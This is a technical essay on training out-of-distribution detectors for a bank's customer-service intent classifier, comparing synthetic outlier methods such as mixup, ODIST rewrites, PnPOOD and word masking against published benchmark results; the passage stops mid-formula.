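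Not all of this loss comes from selection bias. Picking the best of 400 training rounds by test score inflates any result, and choosing by validation score is noisy with only 30 validation anomalies. The gap was only about 2 points on two large networks of research papers, which also had unseen anomaly classes. It was at most 1.4 points on three networks with real fraud labels, but those datasets label only one class of anomaly, so they can't be used to test the effect of unseen classes.

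A developer with a small labelled set who compares methods only on familiar kinds of anomaly could pick one that copes poorly with new kinds. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 algorithms on 61 datasets. Methods designed for scarce labels did best when labels were extremely scarce. On tabular data with 1% of the anomalies labelled, one such method, DevNet, scored 0.555 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best general-purpose classifier scored 0.521. With 10% labelled, the general classifier led by 0.715 to 0.666. General methods also overtook the specialised ones when the test anomalies shifted away from the labelled ones.

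### Using the labelled examples without losing the other kinds

The bank can check for this damage before deployment. Its staff can sort the 100 labelled messages into kinds, leave one kind out, train on the others, and measure recall on the kind they left out. They can then compare that recall with the recall of a detector trained on ID messages alone, at the same false positive rate. Repeating this for each kind shows whether the labelled examples tend to help or hurt detection of messages unlike them. With a dozen messages per kind, the individual figures will be rough, so a consistent pattern across kinds is more reliable than any single figure. The test can't cover kinds that nobody has labelled, and a separate collection of OOD messages would make it stricter.

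If the labelled examples help on some kinds and hurt on others, the bank can run both detectors and flag a message if either one does. To keep the combined false positive rate at or below 5%, it sets each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 2.5%. In the example with kinds A and B, that raises each threshold from 1.645 to 1.96. The detector trained on A still catches 98% of A, and the one trained only on ID data catches 52% of B.

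| | Overall recall, if A is 90% of OOD | Overall recall, if A is 10% of OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ID data only | 64% | 64% |
| Trained on ID data and A | 92% | 33% |
| Both, each at a 2.5% false positive rate | at least 93% | at least 56% |

The combination scores at most 8 points below the ID-only detector when A is rare and at least 29 above it when A is common, so the bank doesn't need to know how common A is. It requires running a second model, and Ye and colleagues did not test such a pair, so the benefit on real messages remains to be measured. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* supports pairing the two kinds of detector, since its supervised model was strong on recurring failures while unsupervised methods did better on unprecedented ones.

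The other way to reduce the harm is to broaden the training set. Using the 100 messages as seeds to gather similar text mostly adds examples of kinds the detector already has. In the clothing experiments, adding a few examples of a missing kind restored recall on boots and sandals. The bank has to make its own examples of kinds that never appeared in the logs.

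## Making examples by mixing data from different known classes

Mixup needs only messages that the bank already has, such as those about lost cards and failed top-ups. Training on mixtures of their representations helps a detector reject messages that fall between known classes. But some mixtures land inside a known class, and mixing can't produce examples outside the region that the known classes span.

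### From ordinary mixup to mixtures labelled OOD

Mixup began as a way to improve ordinary classifiers. It averages two training examples, and it averages their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here x_i and x_j are the inputs, λ is a random weight between 0 and 1, and each y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If λ is 0.7, a balance enquiry mixed with a transfer request has the label "70% balance, 30% transfer". Training on such examples regularises the classifier, or discourages memorising, because the predicted probabilities have to change gradually from one class to the other. In experiments in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018), ordinary mixup cut the error rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 25.6%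 to 21.1%.

Ordinary mixup makes a classifier less confident between classes, but it doesn't reliably improve OOD detection. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) compared image detectors trained with and without it. With mixup, AUROC fell by 3.6% for the highest class probability and by 15.3% and 21.0% for two other scores based on the classifier's outputs. It rose by 2.5% for a nearest-neighbour score and by 6.4% for the paper's own method.

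To make a pseudo-OOD example, we keep the averaged input but replace the averaged label with "other". This greatly increases the loss for mistakes near the known classes. For example, a classifier might give a mixture of 95% balance enquiry and 5% transfer probabilities of 0.95 for "balance", 0.04 for "transfer" and 0.01 for "other". The loss is only 0.21 with the averaged label, which the prediction nearly matches, but 4.61 with the label "other", so training pushes the classifier to reject something very close to a real balance enquiry.

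### Averaging two messages, step by step

Zhan and colleagues apply this to text in four steps:

1. Pick two ID messages at random from different classes, and encode them with BERT as vectors h_α and h_β.
2. Draw a weight θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and average the vectors: $$h^{oos}=\theta h_\beta+(1-\theta)h_\alpha$$
3. Give the average the extra label, "other".
4. Train the classifier on ID messages and mixtures together with the (K+1)-class loss, and adjust BERT at the same time.

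Suppose BERT represented each message with three numbers instead of 768. A lost-card message might be (2, 0, 1) and a top-up message (0, 4, 1). If θ, the weight on the top-up message, is 0.25, the mixture is (1.5, 1, 1). The classifier takes only vectors as input, so it can train on this mixture even though no sentence corresponds to it.

Zhan and colleagues expect mixtures to represent OOD messages close to the known classes. To represent more distant ones, they add sentences from public datasets of questions, restaurant and business reviews, and film reviews. Each training batch contains ID messages, sentences from these datasets, and mixtures in a ratio of roughly 1:1:4, for instance 100, 100 and 400. They chose the ratio by trial and error, within the memory limit of their graphics card.

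### What the mixtures add on CLINC150

To separate the effects of the two sources, Zhan and colleagues trained with each alone and with both. They held out some CLINC150 classes and tested on those classes together with the dataset's 1,200 OOD queries. The table shows F1 on the OOD inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every message, calculated from the make-up of the test set.

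| Classes known | Mixtures only | Borrowed sentences only | Both | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.8 | 36.9 | 92.4 | 89 |
| 50% | 85.0 | 28.8 | 90.3 | 75 |
| 75% | 80.4 | 48.3 | 86.3 | 58 |

Mixtures were far more useful than borrowed sentences in every setting, and using both together worked best. A likely reason is that a classifier can learn to reject borrowed sentences, such as film reviews, without learning where any known class ends. Even a few dozen borrowed sentences helped noticeably. Accuracy varied by only about a point whether they came from customer-service queries, programming questions or the usual mixture of datasets.

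The OOD F1 of 87.8 is slightly lower than the score from flagging every message as OOD. With 25% of classes known, about 80% of the test messages are OOD, so flagging everything gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89. Such a detector would be useless to a customer with a supported request, whereas the classifier trained on mixtures still recognised many known requests, and its F1 averaged over all classes was 71.2. With more classes known, flagging everything does much worse, and the benefit of mixtures is clear from the OOD score alone.

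On the Banking dataset, where the unseen classes closely resemble the known ones, the full method also beat the detectors it was originally compared with. With 25% of classes known, its F1 on OOD inputs was 80.1, against 62.5 for the best competitor. With 75% known, the scores were closer, at 60.7 and 56.9.

### Why 5,000 mixtures per batch did damage

Zhan and colleagues also varied the number of mixtures on Banking with 75% of classes known, keeping 100 ID messages and 100 borrowed sentences in each batch. Overall accuracy changed little over a wide range but dropped significantly at 5,000 mixtures. They suggest that some mixtures fall within known classes, which makes the added examples less accurate.

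That can't be the whole explanation. Contamination, the share of pseudo-OOD examples that in fact belong to a known class, is about the same for 5,000 random mixtures as for 400. What changes is how much the mixtures weigh against the ID messages. Let p(h) be the density of ID messages at a point h, and q(h) the density of mixtures there. If a batch has N ID messages and M mixtures, and we ignore the borrowed sentences, the (K+1)-class loss is smallest when the classifier's probability of "other" is

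$$P(\text{other}\mid h)=\frac{M\,q(h)}{M\,q(h)+N\,p(h)}$$

Suppose that, at some point, ID messages are ten times as dense as mixtures. With N = 100 and M = 400, the probability of "other" there is 4/(4 + 10), or 29%, so an ID message can keep its correct label. With M = 5,000, the probability is 50/(50 + 10), or 83%, and the detector flags the message. An overlap that does little harm with 400 mixtures can therefore cause many false positives with 5,000. Reducing either the overlap or the number of mixtures would help, and the number is easier to change.

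### Three classes on a plane

To see where mixtures fall, suppose the encoder maps each message to a point in the plane, and three known classes fill discs of radius 0.5. Class A is centred at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 0.2). For simplicity, we mix only the centres of A and B.

A mixture with weight t on B lies at (4t, 0). It is inside A when t is below 0.125, and inside B when t is above 0.875, which together account for 25% of uniform weights. It is inside C when

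$$(4t-2)^2+0.2^2<0.5^2$$

This holds for t between 0.385 and 0.615, another 22.9%. In total, about 48% of the mixtures labelled OOD land inside a known class.

Changing how we draw the weight doesn't solve the problem. A common choice is the Beta(a, a) distribution, which is uniform when a is 1. A smaller a makes weights near 0 and 1 more likely, and a larger a makes weights near one half more likely.

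| Weight on B | Inside A or B | Inside C | Total contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 46.0% | 14.7% | 60.7% |
| Uniform | 25.0% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 8.6% | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| Always one half | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Weights closer to 0.5 put fewer mixtures in A and B but more in C. Weights between 0.125 and 0.385, or between 0.615 and 0.875, would avoid all three classes, but finding those ranges requires knowing where C is.

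If an unseen class is centred at (2, 5), no mixture can get near it. The known classes reach a height of at most 0.7, at the top of C, and an average of two heights is never greater than the larger one. The same holds in every direction, so mixtures stay within the convex hull of the points we mix, which is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. A detector may still flag a message at (2, 5), since a classifier gives some answer everywhere. But no mixture has trained it to do so there, so the answer depends on how the classifier happens to extend its boundaries.

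### Manifold intrusion

Guo and colleagues call a collision like the one with C "manifold intrusion". The data manifold is the set of inputs that belong to some class, and a mixture intrudes if it falls on that set with the wrong label. In their example, averaging a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 gives an image that looks very much like an 8, but ordinary mixup labels it half "1" and half "5".

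When a mixture of two examples coincides with a real input, no classifier can satisfy both labels. The real input has one correct class, so a perfect classifier gives that class a probability of 1, but mixup requires it to split the probability between two different classes at the same point. If we label mixtures as out-of-distribution instead, that point is labelled both as a known class and as "other", so the detector must misclassify one of the two examples.

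Intrusion may explain why mixup sometimes does harm. With its default setting, mixup raised the error rate on four of the eight image datasets that Guo and colleagues tested, including from 28.5% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100 cut to a fifth of its size. Their alternative, AdaMixUp, trains one network to choose a range of weights for each pair and another to tell mixtures from real examples. Training favours ranges whose mixtures the second network can recognise. AdaMixUp had a lower error rate than ordinary mixup on all eight datasets. On the full CIFAR-100, the error rate was 25.6% for a plain classifier, 24.8% for AdaMixUp without the second network and 21.0% for the complete method, so avoiding intrusion accounted for most of the improvement.

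A simpler remedy is to mix only nearby examples, as in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022). In the plane, this would mix A with C and C with B, but not A with B, so no mixture would fall inside a third class. Mixtures could still fall inside the two classes being mixed, however. A and C are so close that 50% of uniform mixtures of their centres fall inside one or the other. Ordinary mixup tolerates this, because a mixture close to A has a label close to "A", but a detector trained to call such mixtures OOD would learn to reject real messages.

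### From two dimensions to 768

Mixed examples land in a third class much less often in BERT's 768-dimensional space if the classes are unrelated, because randomly chosen directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. If all class centres lie at a distance R from the middle of the data in unrelated directions, the midpoint of two centres is about 0.71R from each of them and 1.22R from every other centre. The midpoint falls inside a third class only if that class is very broad or shares features with both of the others.

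Related classes are common in a bank's data, though. Banking has separate classes for lost and found cards, and a third request about cards could easily lie between them. Mixtures near the ends of the line also overlap with known classes, because a mixture that is 99% one message is almost that message, whatever the number of dimensions.

The convex-hull limit holds in any number of dimensions, but it becomes less informative as the number grows. The number of training points needed to surround a typical new point grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the data fill, so in hundreds of dimensions, most new balance enquiries would also lie outside the hull of the training messages. Being outside the hull no longer means being far from the known classes, so a mixture may still be usefully close to an OOD message that it can't match exactly.

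If messages vary independently in many dimensions, nearly all the messages in a class lie at a similar distance from its centre. Averaging two messages from different classes partly cancels their individual variation. With equal weights, the mixture's typical distance from the midpoint of the two class centres is 71% of a real message's distance from its own class centre. A detector could learn to use this reduced variation as a shortcut, although real OOD messages don't have it.

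*HiMix* (2026), a paper on recognising AI-generated images, checks for a similar shortcut. In one control experiment, the detector's training data included mixtures of two real images, with each mixture labelled "fake". Its false positive rate on ordinary real images rose only from 1.13% to 1.41%, and the paper concludes that the detector barely relied on traces of mixing. But a detector that had learned to spot those traces would also accept ordinary real images, since they have none. The result is better evidence that labelling mixtures of real images as fake need not cause many false alarms.

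### Mixing at a middle layer

Mixing can happen at any layer of a neural network. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes manifold mixup, which mixes representations at a randomly selected layer. If the input layer is selected, the method is ordinary mixup.

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, use it to make pseudo-OOD images. They split the network into an early part, φ_pre, and a late part, φ_post. Two images from different classes pass through the early part, and a weight λ from a Beta distribution mixes the results:

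$$\tilde{h}=\lambda\,\phi_{pre}(x_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{pre}(x_j),\qquad y_i\neq y_j$$

The mixture then passes through the late part and gets the label K+1. The method forms pairs with little computation by shuffling each training batch, matching it with the original order and skipping pairs from the same class.

Ordinary ID images also help to train the extra class. For each one, the network learns to give the correct class the highest probability and the extra class the second highest. The extra class then works as a threshold that varies with the input, and it gets the highest probability when no known class fits well.

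Mixing at an earlier layer loosens the convex-hull limit because the later layers can be nonlinear. If the later layers square their input, for example, −1 and 1 both become 1, so the hull of their outputs is the single point 1. Their average, 0, stays at 0, which is outside that hull. Mixtures from a middle layer can therefore fall outside the hull of the final representations. However, mixing does not direct them towards the kinds of input that the detector will meet.

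Zhou and colleagues warn that mixing raw inputs can produce something close to a third class, and they prefer mixing at hidden layers because training can improve the representation there. But when Guo and colleagues moved AdaMixUp's mixing to the layer just before the final classification, error rose from 21.0% to 22.2% on CIFAR-100, and the network that detects intrusion could no longer separate mixtures from real examples well. The two papers mixed at different depths and labelled the mixtures differently, so their results don't show which layer is best. Zhan and colleagues mix the encoder's output, which is closer to the late layer where AdaMixUp performed worse.

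### Reaching beyond the known classes

The hull grows if one of the two mixed examples is itself an outlier. In the plane, we could borrow an example at (2, 8) and mix it with the centre of C, giving the borrowed example 62% of the weight. The mixture then lands on the unseen class at (2, 5). This works because the borrowed example lies beyond the unseen class in the right direction from C, which the bank can't check in advance.

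Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, call their version of this MixOE. They mix an ID image with an image from the web, either by averaging the pixels or by pasting part of one into the other. The target probabilities change with the mixture:

$$\tilde{y}=\lambda y_{in}+(1-\lambda)\,U$$

Here λ is the share of the ID image, y_in is its label, and U is the uniform target from outlier exposure. With four classes and λ = 0.7, the ID image's class has a target of 0.7 + 0.3/4, or 0.775. Mixtures close to a known class get a target close to that class's label, which avoids the worst of the conflict caused by labelling them "other".

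The researchers tested MixOE on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Near OOD images came from held-out classes in the same dataset, such as a new bird species, and far OOD images came from the other three datasets. They removed pictures of all four subjects from the web images used for training. The table shows the change in recall at a 5% false positive rate, in percentage points, compared with the same network trained on ID images alone.

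| ID data | Outlier exposure: far / near | MixOE with averaged pixels: far / near | MixOE with pasted parts: far / near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 / −1.3 | +20.0 / +6.1 | +28.0 / +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 / −3.6 | +12.2 / +6.9 | +12.5 / +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 / −1.8 | +6.4 / +5.7 | +5.4 / +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 / −1.0 | +17.6 / +4.3 | +23.2 / +4.3 |

Plain outlier exposure helped only with far OOD images, while mixing helped with both near and far ones. Near OOD images remained hard to detect, with recall on unfamiliar birds rising only from about 22% to 27%. Classification accuracy on the known classes improved by about one point on average, possibly because some mixtures acted as extra training examples for classes with few images.

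Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary mixup between known classes in the same tests. It helped with near-OOD images, though less than MixOE, and rarely with far ones. Simply adding ordinary mixup to outlier exposure lowered accuracy by up to 10%, and near-OOD recall could drop 20% below that of the plain network. The researchers attribute this to intrusion, in which mixtures of known classes can lie close to real outliers but have different labels.

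More recent methods change what they mix or add examples that aren't mixtures. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mixes the classifier's raw scores instead of the images that MixOE mixes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) argues that equal mixtures of known images stay within the ID distribution and cover too little. It therefore fits one Gaussian to all the training representations, samples unlikely points from it, and uses them alongside an equal number of mixtures.

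Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, create outliers without mixing examples. They find the directions in which the training representations vary least and step outwards from the centre of the data along them. They set the step size so that the new point's distance score falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores in a held-out set of ID examples, which makes the point unusual but not trivially easy to reject. For classes spread along a horizontal line, as in the plane example, this produces points above and below the line, where mixtures rarely fall. These points would still be well short of (2, 5), but they would give the detector some information about that direction. In image tests the method outperformed earlier ones on near OOD inputs. Neither paper tests its method on customer messages.

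### Mixing class labels for an image generator

Another approach mixes the class labels given to a generator rather than the examples themselves. Wahd (2024), in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's ten classes to turn random noise and a class label into an image. With only two classes, the labels would be [1, 0] for a cat and [0, 1] for a dog. Wahd added the labels to get [1, 1], an input the model never received in training. Combining the labels for aeroplane and car produced objects with features of both.

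The name "label mixup" is slightly misleading because the method adds the two labels to get [1, 1], which is not on the line between them, instead of averaging them to get [0.5, 0.5]. The resulting image isn't an average of two photographs either, so it can lie outside their convex hull and look like a coherent object instead of a double exposure, though its content still comes from known classes.

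Wahd then trained classifiers on real ID images and these synthetic outliers. With a standard classifier, AUROC rose from 83.7 to 97.6 on images of random noise, but only from 91.3 to 91.9 on CIFAR-100, whose real photographs are more similar to the ID images. Accuracy on known classes fell from 97.0% to 96.5%. A classifier based on the angle between representations gained more on CIFAR-100, from 86.9 to 93.4. Scores fell slightly for some combinations of classifier and test set, so the benefit depends heavily on which classifier is trained on the examples.

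### DROID and a less flattering comparison

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses Zhan and colleagues' mixtures in a newer text detector. It encodes each message twice, with a general-purpose sentence encoder and with one adapted to unlabelled text from the target domain. Both encoders stay fixed. Small trainable networks reduce each encoding to 256 numbers, and the detector joins the two into a vector of 512. It averages these joined vectors with the same formula and uniform weights as Zhan and colleagues, and adds questions from a reading-comprehension dataset as far OOD examples. It usually uses 500 of each per pass through the training data, far fewer than 400 mixtures per batch. At test time, it flags a message if every known class has a probability below 0.7.

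The paper states that its mixtures "lie outside the convex hull of in-domain clusters". This probably refers to each cluster's own hull, as the same sentence goes on to describe sparse regions between classes. The statement can be true in that sense. In the plane, for example, the mixture at (1, 0) is outside discs A, B and C but between A and B. However, no mixture can lie outside the hull of all the clusters together, because that hull by definition contains every average of two points in it. DROID's mixtures therefore represent messages beyond the known classes no better than other methods' mixtures do.

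Rashwan and colleagues also retested Zhan and colleagues' method. The figures below are F1 scores on OOD inputs, averaged over tests with 25%, 50% and 75% of classes known. DA-ADB learns a boundary around each known class and trains on no OOD examples.

| Method | CLINC150 | Banking | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 84.7 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| DA-ADB | 89.8 | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| DROID | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

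Zhan and colleagues' method scored lower than the boundary method on all three datasets, and much lower on StackOverflow. Lang and colleagues describe feature mixing as simple and promising, but these results show that it doesn't always beat careful modelling of the known classes. The size of the gap is uncertain. On StackOverflow with 25% of classes known, Zhan and colleagues originally reported 74.9 for their method, compared with 52.2 in the new table. The new table also has identical rows for one baseline on CLINC150 and StackOverflow, which suggests a copying error.

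DROID's own scores also need careful interpretation. Its test sets for Banking and StackOverflow include the 1,200 OOD queries from CLINC150, most of which are far OOD for a banking or programming classifier. With 25% of Banking's classes known, 82% of the test messages are OOD, so flagging every message as OOD would give an F1 of 90. DROID reaches 96.6 while also classifying known requests well, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than readers would infer from the score alone.

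Much of that improvement comes from the encoder. On Banking, with 25% of classes known and 500 examples of each pseudo-OOD type, DROID's F1 was 90.8 on known classes and 95.6 on OOD messages. Replacing the adapted encoder with an unadapted one lowered these to 65.6 and 89.8, with the same number of mixtures. Rashwan and colleagues conclude that mixtures are especially good at tightening the boundaries of known classes, but the experiment they cite increases mixtures and borrowed questions together, so it can't separate the two effects. In the same experiment, on CLINC150 and Banking, even a few examples of each type typically gave an F1 of 95 to 98 on OOD messages, and the gains levelled off after a few hundred.

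### Can recombination stand in for new meaning?

Everything in a mixture comes from two known classes, so one might doubt that mixtures can teach a detector about unseen ones. A mixture of a lost-card example and a failed top-up example, for instance, contains nothing about mortgages.

The measured gains show that mixtures can help anyway, plausibly because a mixture only needs a representation similar to a new request's, even if their meanings differ. An encoder trained to separate cards from top-ups may have no direction that represents mortgages, so it could place a mortgage request between the known classes, where the classifier has learned from mixtures to answer "other". Training also makes the known classes more compact, which leaves more room between them. Zhan and colleagues' plots of CLINC150 show this effect after training with pseudo-OOD examples.

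The test setup also favours mixing, however. When Zhan and colleagues hold out CLINC150 classes at random, the unseen classes come from the same domains as the known ones, so many of them may well lie between known classes, where the mixtures are. The dataset's separate OOD queries cover other topics, but the published scores combine the two groups, so a gain on held-out classes could hide a weakness on new topics. Using borrowed sentences as well as mixtures raised the score from 87.8 to 92.4, which suggests that mixtures alone missed some kinds of OOD message.

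For the bank, mixing is an easy first step. It can start with a few mixtures per ID message, add some borrowed sentences, and compare the false positive rate on real customer requests with that of a detector trained without mixtures. If the rate is higher with mixtures, the bank should try fewer of them, or weights closer to 0.5. The detector is most likely to miss requests that the encoder places inside a known class, such as a question about a joint account that looks almost the same as one about an existing account. Extra points between classes won't fix that, so the detector needs examples whose words ask for something the bank doesn't offer.

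## Making examples by rewriting known text with a language model

The bank has thousands of supported requests, and changing a word or two would make many of them unsupported. If the assistant has no access to credit scores, for example, replacing "balance" with "credit score" in "What's my balance" produces an OOD message. Language models can make such edits in bulk, and the results often read like real customer messages. But an edit has to change the words that determine the class, and even a successful edit stays close to the original message. A classifier trained only on such rewrites tends to be right about the few messages it flags as OOD but to miss most other OOD messages.

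### One word can change everything or nothing

Images allow cruder methods than text does. *ODIST* (Shu, Benajiba and colleagues, 2021) mentions that some image researchers rotate or flip known pictures to get examples outside the training distribution. A quarter turn makes almost any photograph unusual.

Text has no operation this dependable. In "my card has vanished", replacing "vanished" with "disappeared" keeps the class the same, while replacing "card" with "cat" produces a request that no bank handles. Reordering or paraphrasing a message also usually keeps its class.

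The amount of new wording doesn't show whether a message still makes a known request. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) used ChatGPT to write two kinds of test message for Banking and CLINC150. Negations change an existing message to reject the original request, which can take a single "not". Implicatures express a known request indirectly, and ChatGPT wrote them from invented scenarios without seeing an original message. For example, a customer who writes "a shop I've never visited took 40 pounds from me" may be reporting a stolen card.

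### ODIST on a restaurant booking

ODIST makes its examples in four steps, which Shu and colleagues illustrate with the message "can you make a reservation at the restaurant for tomorrow ?"

1. Split the message into short phrases: "can you", "make a reservation", "at the restaurant" and "for tomorrow ?".
2. Hide one phrase at a time, which gives four incomplete messages.
3. Have BART, a language model that learned to reconstruct damaged text, fill each gap in three ways.
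4. Compare each of the twelve rewrites with the original, using a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and keep only the contradictions.

| Hidden phrase | One of the rewrites | Still a restaurant booking? |
|---|---|---|
| make a reservation | can you please set up a table at the restaurant | Yes |
| make a reservation | can you tell us what you are eating at | No |
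| at the restaurant | can you make a reservation at the hotel for tomorrow | No |

Only about a third of the twelve examples look OOD. Shu and colleagues conclude that most words in a message don't determine its class. They replace whole phrases because replacing or deleting single words produces even fewer OOD examples.

Two messages can contradict each other and still belong to the same class. "Take 50 pounds out of my savings" contradicts "put 50 pounds in my savings", but both are transfers. CLINC150 has a separate class for hotel bookings, so the hotel rewrite is OOD only in experiments that hold that class out. The fourth step can't detect this because it compares the rewrite only with the original message.

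The procedure made 127,092 rewrites from Banking's 9,003 training messages, or about 14 per message. A BERT classifier then trains on the known classes plus an "other" class, with the rewrites as its examples of "other".

Finally, ODIST adds a distance boundary around each class. It takes this from Adaptive Decision Boundary (ADB), the forerunner of the DA-ADB detector that Rashwan and colleagues used for comparison. Each class j has a centre c_j, the average of its messages' vectors, and a learned radius b_j. For a message with vector r, the detector flags it if the classifier predicts "other", or if

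$$\lVert r-c_j\rVert \ge b_j \quad\text{for every class } j$$

The classifier might label a message about a lost cat "lost card", but the detector still flags the message if its vector lies outside all the boundaries.

### What the rewrites add to the boundaries

Shu and colleagues compared ODIST with ADB, which learns the same kind of boundary without pseudo-OOD examples. The table shows F1 on OOD inputs for ADB and then ODIST.

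| Dataset | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 84.6 → 87.1 | 78.4 → 81.3 | 66.5 → 72.0 |
| CLINC150 | 91.8 → 93.4 | 88.7 → 90.6 | 83.9 → 85.9 |
| StackOverflow | 90.9 → 94.4 | 87.3 → 89.6 | 73.9 → 75.2 |

ODIST scored higher than ADB in all nine settings, and F1 on the known classes also rose, by between 0.3 and 4.4 points. The result in any single setting is weaker evidence, because ODIST's OOD scores had standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points over five runs, as large as some of the gains, and the ADB scores come from ADB's original paper. With 25% of Banking's classes known, flagging every message as OOD would give an OOD F1 of 86. Both methods score close to that, though they do better than such a detector on known requests.

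Shu and colleagues write that the benefit shrinks as more classes become known. This holds for overall accuracy on all three datasets, but on Banking the gain in OOD F1 grew from 2.6 points to 5.5. That is encouraging for a bank that already covers most of what its customers ask for, since its situation would be closer to the setting where 75% of classes are known.

### Precise but narrow

In another experiment, Shu and colleagues removed the boundaries and flagged a message only when the classifier predicted "other". These are the results with 25% of classes known.

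| Dataset | Rewrites only: precision / recall | Rewrites and boundaries: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 95.5% / 8.3% | 94.9% / 80.5% |
| CLINC150 | 99.5% / 37.5% | 97.2% / 90.0% |
| StackOverflow | 95.6% / 19.0% | 94.0% / 94.9% |

When the classifier flagged a CLINC150 message as OOD, it was almost always right, but it missed more than 60% of the OOD messages. On Banking it missed more than 90%. The rewrites therefore seem to be mostly genuine OOD examples that cover a small part of what is OOD. BART replaces only one phrase of each original message, usually with text that fits the rest. A restaurant booking can become a hotel booking, but is unlikely to become a question about tyre pressure.

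Introducing new words matters. On CLINC150, deleting half the words in a message instead of replacing a phrase gave a recall of 7.3%, and reordering half the words gave 5.0%.

Shu and colleagues attribute the low recall to a lack of variety in the rewrites. Their training procedure probably contributed too, because it kept the classes balanced within each batch. With 38 of CLINC150's classes known, "other" then supplies about one example in 39, so where rewrites and known messages are equally dense, the best prediction gives "other" a probability of only 2.6%. With Zhan and colleagues' ratio of four mixtures to each known message, that probability would be 80%. Zhan and colleagues' mixtures-only classifier, which also had no boundaries, reached an F1 of 87.8 on CLINC150, compared with 53.9 for the rewrites. Mixtures may cover more of the space, but the two results don't show how much more,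 because the weight given to "other" differed so greatly.

The boundaries raise recall but also produce more false positives, which the precision figures don't show clearly. In the Banking test with 25% of classes known, about three quarters of the messages are OOD, so even a detector that wrongly rejects many customers can have high precision. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 1% without boundaries and 13% with them. A bank that receives mostly supported requests would notice that difference within a day.

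Without boundaries, precision on Banking fell from 95.5% to 68.3% as the known share of classes rose from 25% to 75%. Most of this fall comes from the test set, which has far fewer OOD messages when more classes are known. The false positive rate implied by the same arithmetic rose only from about 1.2% to 1.7%. Shu and colleagues suggest that rewrites are more likely to resemble another known class, as with the hotel booking, when more classes are known. This is plausible, but it would explain only the smaller part of the fall.

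Boundary methods have since improved without using rewrites. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, replace ADB's balls with ellipsoids, which can be long in directions where a class varies and narrow elsewhere. They shrink these boundaries with mixtures of known messages. Averaged over the three shares of known classes, their method beat earlier ones by 0.5 to 2.7 points, depending on the dataset and measure. They did not test ODIST, so it is unclear whether its rewrites would still help a better boundary.

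### Steering the text with a word list

In *PnPOOD*, Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig (2021) keep only the first two words of a known text and have a language model write a continuation about something else.

Rawat and colleagues generate text with the Plug and Play Language Model, which steers a large language model such as GPT-2 without retraining it. As the model generates text, the method adjusts its internal activations to make words from a chosen list more likely. In one example, the ID data are newsgroup posts about computers, and the original text begins "This article includes answers". From the seed "This article" and a list containing words such as "astronomy", "biology", "earth" and "climate", the model generates a sentence about a study of the global climate. They discard generated texts that are too far from the ID data, then train the classifier on the rest with outlier exposure.

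The experiments used three subjects from the 20 Newsgroups collection: computers, sports and politics. In each, one subject was ID and another was OOD at test time. The word lists came from two other subjects, science and religion. For comparison, other runs used real science and religion posts as the training outliers. Here are the averages over the six pairs of subjects.

| Training | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
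|---|---|---|
| ID posts only | 64 | 69% |
| ID posts and real outside posts | 87 | 28% |
| ID posts and generated text | 90 | 22% |

The generated text did better than the real posts on all six pairs, by 1 to 7 points of AUROC. However, most of the improvement comes from having any outliers at all. The classifier was also small and of an older type, and it sorted computer posts into their groups with only 48% accuracy, so the gain might differ with a stronger model.

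In one failure, a classifier of computer posts was tested on a post from an apple.com address asking how to remove the springs from a truck. The dataset groups cars and motorcycles with sports, so the classifier should have been unsure. But its highest class probability was 0.65 after ordinary training, 0.84 after training with real outliers and 0.98 after training with generated ones. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the words "apple" and "com" caused the error. If so, training on texts about climate and religion had made the classifier more likely to accept any text containing a computing word.

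The word list also reintroduces selection bias. Rawat and colleagues extracted it from real OOD text. The bank could write its own list, with words like "mortgage", "landlord" and "inheritance", but the detector would get no examples of any kind of request its staff forgot. The later paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) gets its OOD text from a large language model instead of an outside source, for tasks such as detecting toxic messages.

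### Masking the words that signal the class

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, take a simpler approach that generates no sentences. They remove the words that mark a message as belonging to its class, and stop as soon as the rest no longer looks like in-distribution data.

To decide when to stop, they use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

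$$M(x)=\min_k\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

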